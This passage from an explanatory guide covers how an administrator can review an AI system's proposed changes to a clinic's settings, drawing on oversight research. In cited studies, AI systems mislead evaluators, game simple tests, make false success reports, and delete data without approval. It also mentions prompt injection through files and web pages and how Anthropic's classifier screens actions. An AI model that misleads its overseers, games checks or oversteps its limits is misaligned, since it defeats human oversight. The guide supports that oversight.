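Unlike the participants in the meal experiment, the administrator has time to investigate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people who could question an AI system or look things up. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports a view one already holds.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned an OpenAI model that had answered three of their four questions correctly. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

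Before questioning the model, half of them also read arguments it had written for *both* answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. It did make them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

In the second study, which was closer to a serious review, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent around 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people found support for some of the answer's claims and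 so became more confident in its conclusion.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, as freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful. If the clinic's system ends a proposal with "to verify this, check the following", the administrator should first decide on her own check.

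Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 of the others, and two did worse than almost everyone. With only ten people, this is only weak evidence that the AI answer added little for people willing to look things up.

Participants in both studies guessed before they saw the AI's answer, but guessing first didn't protect them. They knew so little about the subjects that their first guesses were barely better than chance, and guesses like that are easy to give up. The administrator's first answer will be more useful if it is based on a fact, such as a count from the separate log.

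### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Other research finds explanations more useful. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats checking as a decision about effort. When a task was hard to do alone, people used the explanations and followed wrong advice less often. Making the explanations harder to understand had the opposite effect. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance. *AI Watchdog* specifies that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

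A simple version of this reasoning fits the clinic. Suppose that a check takes *c* minutes, that the proposal is harmful with probability *q*, and that approving a harmful one costs *L* minutes of repair. If the check always finds the fault, it is worth making when

*c < q·L.*

At the clinic, *q* is 2 in 40, or 0.05. A 10-minute check is worthwhile if a harmful change would take more than 200 minutes to repair. If an explanation leads her straight to the right log entry and cuts the check to 2 minutes, that threshold falls to 40 minutes, so many more proposals would be worth checking.

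Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks, no explanation makes verification easy. This fits Bansal's results quite well, because highlighting a sentence in a beer review saves little effort when people can judge the whole review in 17 seconds.

Suppose a clinic administrator reads two explanations for slow searches. The first reads, "Searches are slow because the disk is nearly full, which delays file access." The second reads, "Searches slow down at 2 p.m. every day, when the scan-indexing job starts. Pause it tomorrow and time a search." The second may be wrong, but she can find out in one afternoon, whereas the first sounds just as reasonable and gives her no test to run.

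### From advice to approval

In most of these experiments, the AI systems were answering questions about meals, reviews and law, not asking permission to change themselves. Their answers also had no effect on what participants would see later, whereas an approved change to the clinic's alerts can hide its own results. But the administrator knows her clinic far better than Recchia's freelancers knew Lojban, which should help her.

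Code review is closer to her situation. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about code changes written by people and by AI. Of these, 64.9% said they start with less trust in the AI-written changes. If doubts remained, 19.4% would block a person's change and 43.9% would block an AI-written one.

However, people may not act as cautiously as they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as written by AI or by a person had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. If this carries over to the clinic, it is a good reason to send back any proposal that is too complicated to follow and ask for it in smaller parts.

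### How approval can train persuasive wording

The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn of, in which approvals train the system, can produce persuasive wording without anyone intending it. Suppose that the system describes its harmful proposals in two styles, one plain and one fluent, and uses each half the time. The operator approves 50% of the plain ones and 70% of the fluent ones. If each round of training makes a style more or less common in proportion to its approvals, the fluent share after *n* rounds is

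*0.7ⁿ ÷ (0.7ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ).*

That is 84% after five rounds and 97% after ten. The changes are as harmful as before, but the operator now approves nearly 70% of them instead of 60%. Even without retraining, a system that looks up its past successful proposals and imitates them would drift in the same direction.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence for this. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model, called a reward model, doing the rating in their place. The researchers trained small language models this way on two tasks: answering questions about a long passage, with an argument for the answer, and writing short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one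 from general chatbot preferences. They had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so for the programming task they rewarded passing the two simplest.

They then asked 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after the training. Readers had 3 minutes for each answer, and students had 10 minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
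|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise.

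After training, the models argued for wrong answers about the passages more consistently, with better-chosen quotations and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read, so students relied on writing tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all the student's own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of approval, the resulting model misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than training in general.

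These models are old and small, and the judges had only a few minutes, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. But OpenAI has since described a similar mechanism to explain its o3 model's false reports, and its confessions method is one attempt to counter it.

The operator also has some influence over what her approvals reward. If she returns every proposal that doesn't explain how to undo the change, the system may learn to include a working undo step or just a sentence that looks like one, so she should test the step now and then.

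### A reading order for proposals

The administrator can limit the effect of wording by reading a proposal in a fixed order.

1. **Write down an expected answer.** Software already shows her which settings a proposal touches. Before she opens the text, she uses information the system didn't write to note what change, if any, she would make to those settings.
2. **Read the change before its description.** She looks at the old and new values of each setting. Once she has read the system's reasons, she will find it harder to see the values in any other way.
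3. **Restate it in a standard form.** In her own words, she answers five questions: what changes, who is affected, how to undo it, what happens if nothing is done, and what is missing. If the system fills in the form, it is one more self-report.
4. **Reverse the frame.** She turns gains into losses and percentages into counts. She also imagines that the new settings are already in place and that the system is proposing to go back to the old ones. If she would reject both proposals, she is probably just favoring whatever exists now.
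5. **Name what would change the decision.** She picks one fact that would reverse her answer, and checks it. After Recchia's second study, it seems wise to look for a fact that would prove the proposal wrong, because she can nearly always find something that supports it.

Nobody has tested these five steps together. The third and fourth have the best support, because DeKay found that complete descriptions removed more than half of the framing effect. The first rests on Buçinca's mixed results. Following the steps in order also takes effort, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can add to mental load and worsen people's work. She should use the steps only for the ten proposals a week that get a full hour.

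### "Cut alert noise by 60%", rewritten

For the alert proposal, the administrator starts with the separate log, which contains 50 alerts from the past month. She remembers ignoring many warnings about slow searches, and the log has about 20 that cleared by themselves. She writes down, "Could lose about 20 of 50." Then she looks at the new settings and counts how many of last month's alerts would not have reached her under them.

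| Setting | Now | Proposed | Alerts lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a search must be slow | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 21 |
| Failed backups in a row | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong passwords on one staff account | 5 | 20 | 3 |

The total is 30 of 50, so "60%" is accurate. But she expected to lose about 20, and the difference tells her where to look. The word "noise" covers nine alerts that she had never thought of as noise. She fills in the form:

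| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What changes? | 30 alerts a month stop arriving: 21 about slow searches, 6 about failed backups, 3 about wrong passwords |
| Who is affected? | Me, patients whose new records have no backup copy, and staff whose accounts someone may be trying to enter |
| How do I undo it? | Reset three numbers, which takes a minute. I can't get back a warning I never received |
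| What happens if nothing is done? | About 50 alerts a month, 21 of which I would ignore |
| What is missing? | What the other nine alerts turned out to be, and why one proposal contains three changes |

She can answer part of the last question from the log. Four of the six backup alerts were for single failures, and in each case the next night's backup copied the missed records. The other two came on the first and second nights of a failure that continued until she fixed it. Under the new setting, her phone would have rung on the third night, with three days of new records uncopied instead of one. It would never ring if the backup failed two nights out of every three.

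Then she asks the reverse question: if her phone already stayed silent until the third failure, would she accept six more alerts a month to hear about a failure two nights sooner? She would, and she feels the same about the password alerts. She would change her mind about the search alerts if any of the 21 had been the first sign of something worse, so she compares their times with the rest of the log. She finds no other fault on those days.

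She rejects the proposal and asks for the search setting change by itself. It would remove 21 of the 50 alerts, or 42%, and her phone would still ring after the first failed backup.

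## Getting a second opinion from another person or model

The administrator could judge the alert proposal because she could count the alerts and knew which ones mattered. Another proposal in the same week's batch is harder to judge. A backup program now copies every patient file every night, and the system proposes making one full copy on Sunday nights and saving only the day's changes on the other six. She can easily read the settings, but she has never run backups this way and doesn't know what could go wrong.

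A second reviewer may know something she doesn't, or notice something she missed. She could realistically use four kinds:

| Reviewer | What it can add | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A human colleague | Knowledge of the clinic that no model has | Has little time, and may simply agree with her |
| A different model | Some different blind spots | Shares many other blind spots with the first model |
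| The same model in a fresh session | A look at the change without the conversation that produced it | Has the same gaps in its knowledge |
| Two models arguing opposite sides | A case against the change as well as for it | Neither may think of the real problem |

### What an interested adviser can convey

People who give advice often have a stake in the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the decision maker and wants something slightly different. The decision maker knows their interests differ and allows for it. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the adviser reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the more information he can convey.

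Suppose an engineer from the system's supplier advises her on how much of the maintenance budget to spend on storage. The right share, *θ*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and he would like her to spend *b* percentage points more than that. In a standard version of the model, which appears in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, each person's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual spending, *a*, and what that person wants:

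*her payoff = −(θ − a)², his payoff = −(θ + b − a)².*

Suppose *b* is 10, so he wants her to spend 10 percentage points more than the right share. If she took exact figures at face value, he would add 10 to each. She would learn to subtract 10, he would add more, and his figures would become useless. But he can credibly say whether the right share is above or below 30%. If he says "below", she spends 15%, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", she spends 65%. When the right share is exactly 30%, he wants 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so he gains nothing by lying. He can credibly distinguish at most two ranges when *b* is 10 and seven when *b* is 1. When *b* is 25 or more, he can tell her nothing useful.

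In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) found that consulting a second adviser after the first always helps the decision maker if the two are biased in opposite directions, though "a cabinet of extremists is of no value." *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version, adds that consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, and that letting opposed advisers answer each other can reveal the whole truth. A storage salesman would therefore add nothing to the engineer's advice, because he also wants her to spend more. Her accountant, who wants her to spend less, would be a better choice.

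These results depend on strong assumptions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that models of this kind assume nobody can check the adviser's claims and the adviser loses nothing by lying. The administrator, however, can check some claims against her logs. The models also assume that advisers know the truth and that the decision maker knows their biases, but an AI reviewer may be honestly mistaken, and nobody can tell the administrator how it is biased.

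But she can tell a model which side to argue, which she can't do with the supplier's engineer, so an opposed adviser is easy to arrange. By analogy, the warning about advisers with the same bias also applies to reviewers with the same mistaken belief, even if neither has a stake in the outcome.

### Hearing one side or both

When an AI system proposes a change and gives its reasons, the reviewer gets advice from only one side. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and compare it with debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one.

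Early results were mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, wrote critiques of code to help people find errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes that line of work as helpful but notes that AI critics also invent problems. Also in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found that without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

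Later experiments with human judges are more encouraging about debate but quite discouraging about one-sided advice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on factual claims about COVID-19. Among judges who started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a session with a single adviser.

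Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance.

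Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. Judging by the percentages, each of these two groups probably had fewer than 100 people, which is too few to show that debate ended up reliably ahead of the single adviser. The administrator would be wrong to let the winner of a debate decide for her, but she gets more from the losing side's best point if she can check it.

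Debate has another weakness as a safeguard. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that the simple form assumes the two debaters really oppose each other. Two copies of one model may both overlook the same fault, and then the debate won't address it.

### Asking colleagues separately

When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In another condition, small groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. This did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. An operator with two colleagues should therefore collect a written verdict from each before they talk.

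AI judges on panels also tended to conform. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges who held the right answer against a majority gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer against a majority corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The researchers told the judges what to believe at the start, so the rates may differ for ordinary reviewers, but they are a good reason not to ask several copies of one model to reach a consensus.

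A colleague probably helps most by knowing things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people who could question a model did better than either people or the model alone. They concluded that participants may have just answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did best when the person was better at the task than the AI system.

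A receptionist at the clinic who knows nothing about backups may know that Saturday is the busiest day for new patients. This matters for the backup proposal because by Saturday night a restore would depend on every file saved since Sunday.

### The same model in a fresh session

Asking the system whether it is sure is the easiest way to get a second opinion, but probably the worst. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions, either in the conversation where the action appeared as the model's own or in a new one. The models often rated the same action more favorably when it appeared as their own. In one coding test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch written under malicious instructions hidden in the files.

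The leniency was greatest for bad work. In another coding test, Khullar and colleagues measured how often a model rated a random working patch above a random broken one. It did so 99% of the time in a fresh session, but 89% of the time when it rated the patch in the same response that produced it. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. Merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the problem seems to come from the conversation.

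A fresh session removes that leniency but may not find many more faults. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. He scored reviews by combining the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original conversation and 27.1% for a single review there. The difference between the fresh session and the single review was not statistically significant. Song had to discard one set of results because he could not verify where they came from, so these conclusions need replication.

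### How much a different model adds

A model from another developer has different training, so it might catch different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up on the same 150 errors, compared reviews by a fresh session of Claude with reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude, fresh session | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 |
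| Both of the above combined | 85 |
| Two fresh sessions of Claude combined | 64 |

The mixed pair found 85 of the 150 errors, 21 more than two sessions of Claude. If the models in the mixed pair had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together, so they tended to miss some of the same errors.

GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it was a good reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors for which Song had complete results, while the mixed pair found 82. The difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so a weak reviewer is a poor choice even if it comes from a different company.

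False objections would take up much of the operator's time. Around 70% of the findings from Claude and GPT-5.4 in these reviews matched no planted error, although some may have pointed to real faults that Song hadn't planted. He matched findings to errors automatically and didn't check the matches by hand.

### Why models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%.

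A majority vote among models doesn't remove errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the votes alone didn't show which model was right.

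These percentages describe which wrong answer models choose, not how often two reviewers miss the same fault, so the administrator can't use them to estimate how often her own checks will fail together. They are still a strong reason not to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

Overlapping training data is one likely reason that different models make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. But accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using models from two companies doesn't solve the problem. The researchers did not test how much of this correlation comes from the training data.

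Models also tend to favor text that resembles their own. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, including their own and, to some extent, that of related models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model also adopts another source's mistake more readily when it tends towards the same mistake. A reviewer that shares the first model's tendencies would then be most likely to accept the errors they have in common, which are the ones the operator most needs it to catch.

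Confident closing statements can also mislead AI judges. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions, including some where the agent announced a refund or booking that did not exist. Judges rated sessions with such claims as more complete, whether or not the claims were true. No judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

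### What the reviewer should see

If an agent's explanations can mislead a reviewer, one remedy is to hide them. Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode describes a classifier that allows or blocks Claude's actions. The classifier receives the user's requests and the action Claude is about to take. Software first removes Claude's explanations and the output of its tools, such as the contents of files and web pages.

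The classifier doesn't see Claude's messages, so Claude can't persuade it that an action is safe because "the user implicitly approved it earlier". Removing tool output also keeps malicious instructions in a web page from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic included both Claude's messages and tool output, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions.

Hiding too much from the classifier also causes errors. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Even the version Anthropic chose lacks some context, so if Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found the name in a list or made it up.

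The evidence for hiding only the closing message is mixed. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, randomized whether judges saw a coding agent's closing message and found no sign that it made them accept more failed work, possibly because they could also read the code. In Advani's tests, the judges never exceeded 0.65, even in versions without the closing message or without any agent prose. Hiding the agent's argument removes one source of error, but the reviewer also needs good evidence. FaithDetector, for example, did well at checking agents' claims when it had the full record of the work.

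Li also found that judges accepted more failed code from more capable agents, so a reviewer that is good enough for the clinic's system today may no longer be good enough after the supplier upgrades that system.

Earlier verdicts can also bias a reviewer. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), researchers told an AI judge that an expert had found an agent's file sorting unsuccessful. The judge found that the agent had sorted the files correctly, but invented a problem outside the task to justify failing the work. The operator should therefore withhold her own opinion until the reviewer has answered.

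At the clinic, the reviewer should get the old and new settings, the relevant log entries, and the administrator's own statement of what the backups are for. It should not see the proposal's title, reasons or risk label at first. If the reviewer needs to know why a staff account is closing, the administrator can supply the payroll office's list of leavers instead of the system's explanation.

### A procedure for the backup proposal

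The administrator has an hour for this proposal, and the second opinion has to fit within it.

1. **Choose a reviewer that didn't write the proposal.** She uses a strong model from a different developer, in a fresh session. The clinic's system doesn't choose the reviewer or write its instructions.
2. **Give evidence before argument.** She supplies the settings, last month's backup log and her requirement that the clinic must never lose more than one day of records. She saves the reviewer's first verdict. Only then does she show it the system's reasons, and she asks which of them, if any, changes that verdict and what evidence supports it.
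3. **Ask for the strongest objection.** "Is this safe?" invites a yes. She asks instead for the most serious way the change could harm the clinic, and for a test that would show the objection is wrong.
4. **Follow a rule for disagreement written in advance.** Otherwise she may side with whichever reviewer agrees with her first impression.

The reviewer objects that a restore after Saturday's backup would need seven files: Sunday's full copy and the six nightly files since. If each file has a 1% chance of being damaged, which is an invented figure, the chance that all seven are readable is

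*0.99⁷ = 93%.*

A single full copy would be readable 99% of the time. The reviewer suggests running the new schedule on a spare disk for a week, removing Wednesday's file, and trying to restore Saturday's records. If they come back complete, the objection is wrong. The records come back incomplete, so she rejects the proposal and asks for one that keeps a full copy every night.

She needs the rule for disagreement because an objection is only a clue. Suppose that 1.5 of the ten proposals she reviews fully each week are harmful, as in the sorted plan. Suppose also that the reviewer objects to half of the harmful ones and to a fifth of the 8.5 good ones. The chance that a proposal is harmful, before she does any checking of her own, is then:

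| What the reviewer says | Chance that the proposal is harmful |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 15% |
| It objects | 31% |
| It doesn't object | 10% |

In this example, more than two thirds of the objections are wrong, but a proposal is still twice as likely to be harmful once the reviewer has objected to it. A sensible rule is to hold any proposal with a serious objection until someone can resolve the objection with a test or a log entry. If the reviewer doesn't object, the person approving the proposal still does her own check.

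The rule should also cover disagreements that don't end. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The administrator has nobody above her to ask, so she could allow two revisions and then reject the proposal.

### When there is no colleague

An operator who works alone can still get a useful second opinion from a model. She should ask her supplier which model runs the clinic's system, because two products with different names may use the same model. She should also remove patient details from anything she sends outside the clinic.

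For the few changes she couldn't undo, a second opinion from a person is worth the extra trouble. She could arrange with the administrator of another clinic to review each other's hardest proposals, or pay an independent technician for an hour. The supplier's engineer will know the system best, and she should ask him factual questions, but he has an interest in defending its work.

If she can't reach anyone, she can write down her decision and her strongest objection to it, then look at the settings again the next day before rereading her notes. Nobody has tested how well this works for approving an AI system's proposals, and she will still have the same gaps in her knowledge. If neither she nor any reviewer can explain what a change would do, she should not approve it. For the backups, this means the nightly full copies continue.

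## Reviewing the changes together and not only one by one

Refusing the backup proposal left the clinic with what it already had. A refusal can only keep things as they are, so whoever writes the proposals has an advantage even when the operator judges every proposal correctly.

### The advantage of making the offer

Suppose the service keeps its log of staff searches for 150 days. The administrator would prefer 90, which is long enough to trace most complaints without storing patients' names for months longer than necessary. She considers a period that is too long as bad as one that is too short by the same number of days. The system scores settings mainly by how much disk space they free, so it would score 10 days highest.

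She wants 90 days and the present setting is 60 days away from that, so any setting from 30 to 150 is no worse for her than the present one. The system proposes 30. If she accepts, the setting will still be 60 days from what she wants, and the system will get all the gain from the change.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes this advantage for school boards and other public bodies that put their budgets to a vote. In the model, a body that wants as much money as possible makes one offer, and voters can only accept it or keep a fallback. The worse the fallback is for voters, the more the proposer can get. In one example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in bad shape, even though under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best new bridge would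 be the same whatever the old one's condition, provided it was worth building at all.

At the clinic, the system also describes the fallback, and its description may be false. If it wrongly reports that backup copies preserve the searches for another 20 days, the current setting will seem as bad to the administrator as 170 days. She would then accept any setting down to 10 days, which is further from the 90 she wants than the current setting is.

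| What she can do | What she believes the present is | Result | Distance from 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse | 150 days (true) | 30 days | 60 |
| Accept or refuse | 170 days (false) | 10 days | 80 |
| Amend the number | Either | 90 days | 0 |

A proposer can also gain without saying anything false. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) found in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* that a proposer who controls what the veto holder learns gains power by revealing part of the truth, if the two are likely to want sufficiently different things.

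The right to amend removes the advantage in this example. If the approval screen lets the administrator type in a number, she types 90. Without that right, she can still refuse 30 and ask for something closer to 90, which Romer and Rosenthal's voters can't do because they get only one offer. She loses nothing by refusing, since 150 is no worse for her than 30. But she has to know what she wants in either case, and that is easier for a number of days than for a backup schedule.

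### Whether approved steps can lead anywhere

A long series of reasonable changes, each approved on its own, can lead to a terrible outcome, but only under certain conditions. This is a common worry. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay (Huang, 2026), warns that "a sequence of individually approved operations can produce one catastrophic outcome."

Suppose one person approves a change only if the whole service would be at least as good with it as without it. Suppose also that her information is true and her preferences are stable and consistent, so if she prefers B to A and C to B, she also prefers C to A. Each approval then leaves her at least as well off by her own standards as before, so she can't end up worse off however many changes she approves. In the log example, once the setting is 30 she will refuse anything shorter, so the system can't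 reach 10 by way of 25 and 20.

The idea that whoever controls the proposals can lead a group anywhere comes from research on voting, where this argument fails. Suppose three managers ran the clinic by majority vote and ranked four plans as follows. (The rankings come from an example in Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*.)

| Manager | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
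|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Plan 1 | Plan 4 | Plan 3 | Plan 2 |
| Second | Plan 3 | Plan 2 | Plan 1 | Plan 4 |
| Third | Plan 2 | Plan 1 | Plan 4 | Plan 3 |

The clinic starts with plan 1. Two of the three managers prefer plan 2 to plan 1, two prefer plan 3 to plan 2, and two prefer plan 4 to plan 3. After three votes they have plan 4, which all three like less than plan 1. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each manager's own preferences are consistent. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when a vote covers several issues at once, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any outcome to almost any other. McKelvey noted that the series can even end at an outcome that is worse for everyone.

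Ali, Bernheim and colleagues found that even when voters look ahead, a proposer who adapts each offer to the last vote gets her favorite outcome in many settings, if she has enough rounds. But Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that plausible voting procedures will probably produce outcomes near the center of opinion. The clinic's administrator has a protection that the three managers lack, because she holds a veto and her decisions don't have to be consistent with anyone else's.

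For the clinic to drift somewhere she wouldn't choose, one of the assumptions about her has to fail. That can happen in four ways:

- She misjudges what a change will do.
- Changes that are harmless separately do harm together.
- Her standards shift from one decision to the next.
- Something changes that nobody asked her to approve.

Approved changes can cause harm in combination. In March, for example, the administrator lets the system copy the patient list into a folder for printing address labels. In April, she lets the supplier's engineers open a different folder of error reports. In May, she approves merging the two folders to tidy up the disk. The supplier can now read the patient list, although no proposal mentioned giving it access.

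Standards can shift in equally ordinary ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who plan to save for retirement but prefer one more small indulgence each time they could put money aside. Similarly, an administrator may want a test restore every month but approve each request to postpone it for a week because that week is busy.

Most of Huang's cases involve changes that nobody approved. In one, an Amazon coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a 13-hour outage. In another, an agent kept deleting a Meta researcher's emails after she had told it to stop. These cases provide little evidence about what happens when a person approves each step.

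### Why approved changes turn out worse than they looked

An operator's errors can cause drift even if they are random and unbiased. Suppose the true values of proposals follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so most proposals are harmful. The operator estimates each value with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and she approves every proposal whose estimated value is positive.

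The changes she approves have an average value of about −0.08. If she made no errors, the average would be +0.53. In general, if the true values have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and her error has standard deviation *τ*, the average value of an approved change is

*μ + (σ² ÷ √(σ² + τ²)) · φ(a) ÷ Φ(a), where a = μ ÷ √(σ² + τ²).*

Here *φ(a)* is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and *Φ(a)* is the area under it to the left of *a*. With *μ* = −1 and *σ* = *τ* = 1, *a* is −0.71, the ratio *φ(a) ÷ Φ(a)* is 1.30, and the average is −1 + 0.71 × 1.30, or −0.08.

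She approves a harmful proposal only if her error makes it look better than it is, but harmful proposals are so common in this example that they make up 55% of the changes she approves. Her estimates of the approved changes average +0.83. After ten approvals, the estimates in her notes would add up to a gain of 8.3, while the service would be 0.8 worse than when she started. She might discover this by measuring the service, but not by rereading her notes.

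The clinic's proposals are much better overall than those in the first example. If 5% were harmful, as at the clinic, and the operator's errors were the same size, approved changes would average +1.81 and she would estimate their average at +1.97, so the gap would hardly matter. But a particular kind of proposal could still be mostly bad, as proposals to shorten logs might be if the system undervalues logs. For such a group, the operator should require more than a positive estimate before approving a change. In the first example, approving only changes she estimates above +1 would raise the average of the approved changes from −0.08 to +0.32.

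The calculation assumes that proposals arrive at random, but a proposer may choose the one that suits it best. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) advises anyone who receives a proposal to ask why the proposer chose it. In the paper's main example, the responder would gain on average from an option picked at random. If the proposer picks its own favorite and the responder can't evaluate it, she still gains on average when the proposer had up to three options, but loses on average when it had four or more.

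In a version of the example where the responder can evaluate a proposal one time in four and the proposer has eight options, the responder's suspicion causes most of the harm. The proposer offers something that benefits both sides 84% of the time, but the responder approves only about 17% of the proposals she can't evaluate, and about a third overall, because approving more would tempt the proposer to exploit her. Both sides would be better off if she could evaluate more of the proposals.

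The proposer in this model calculates its advantage, which a records system making honest mistakes doesn't do. But a system that learns from approvals could come to behave similarly. In either case, the administrator can ask why she got this proposal.

### Thirty cuts of 2%

Some losses are too small to matter on their own. Suppose the nightly backup finishes 300 minutes before the clinic opens, which leaves time to run it again if it fails. The system proposes a useful new overnight task that would cut this margin by 2%, or 6 minutes. The administrator approves it, and over the following months she approves 29 more changes that each cut the remaining margin by 2%. What is left is

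*0.98³⁰ = 55%,*

or 164 minutes. If a backup takes three hours, she can no longer repeat a failed one before the first patient arrives.

Every approval could still have been right. If each new task was worth more to her than the minutes it used, the total was worth it too, by the consistency argument. But she goes wrong if she counts 6 minutes as nothing because she can't see what difference they make.

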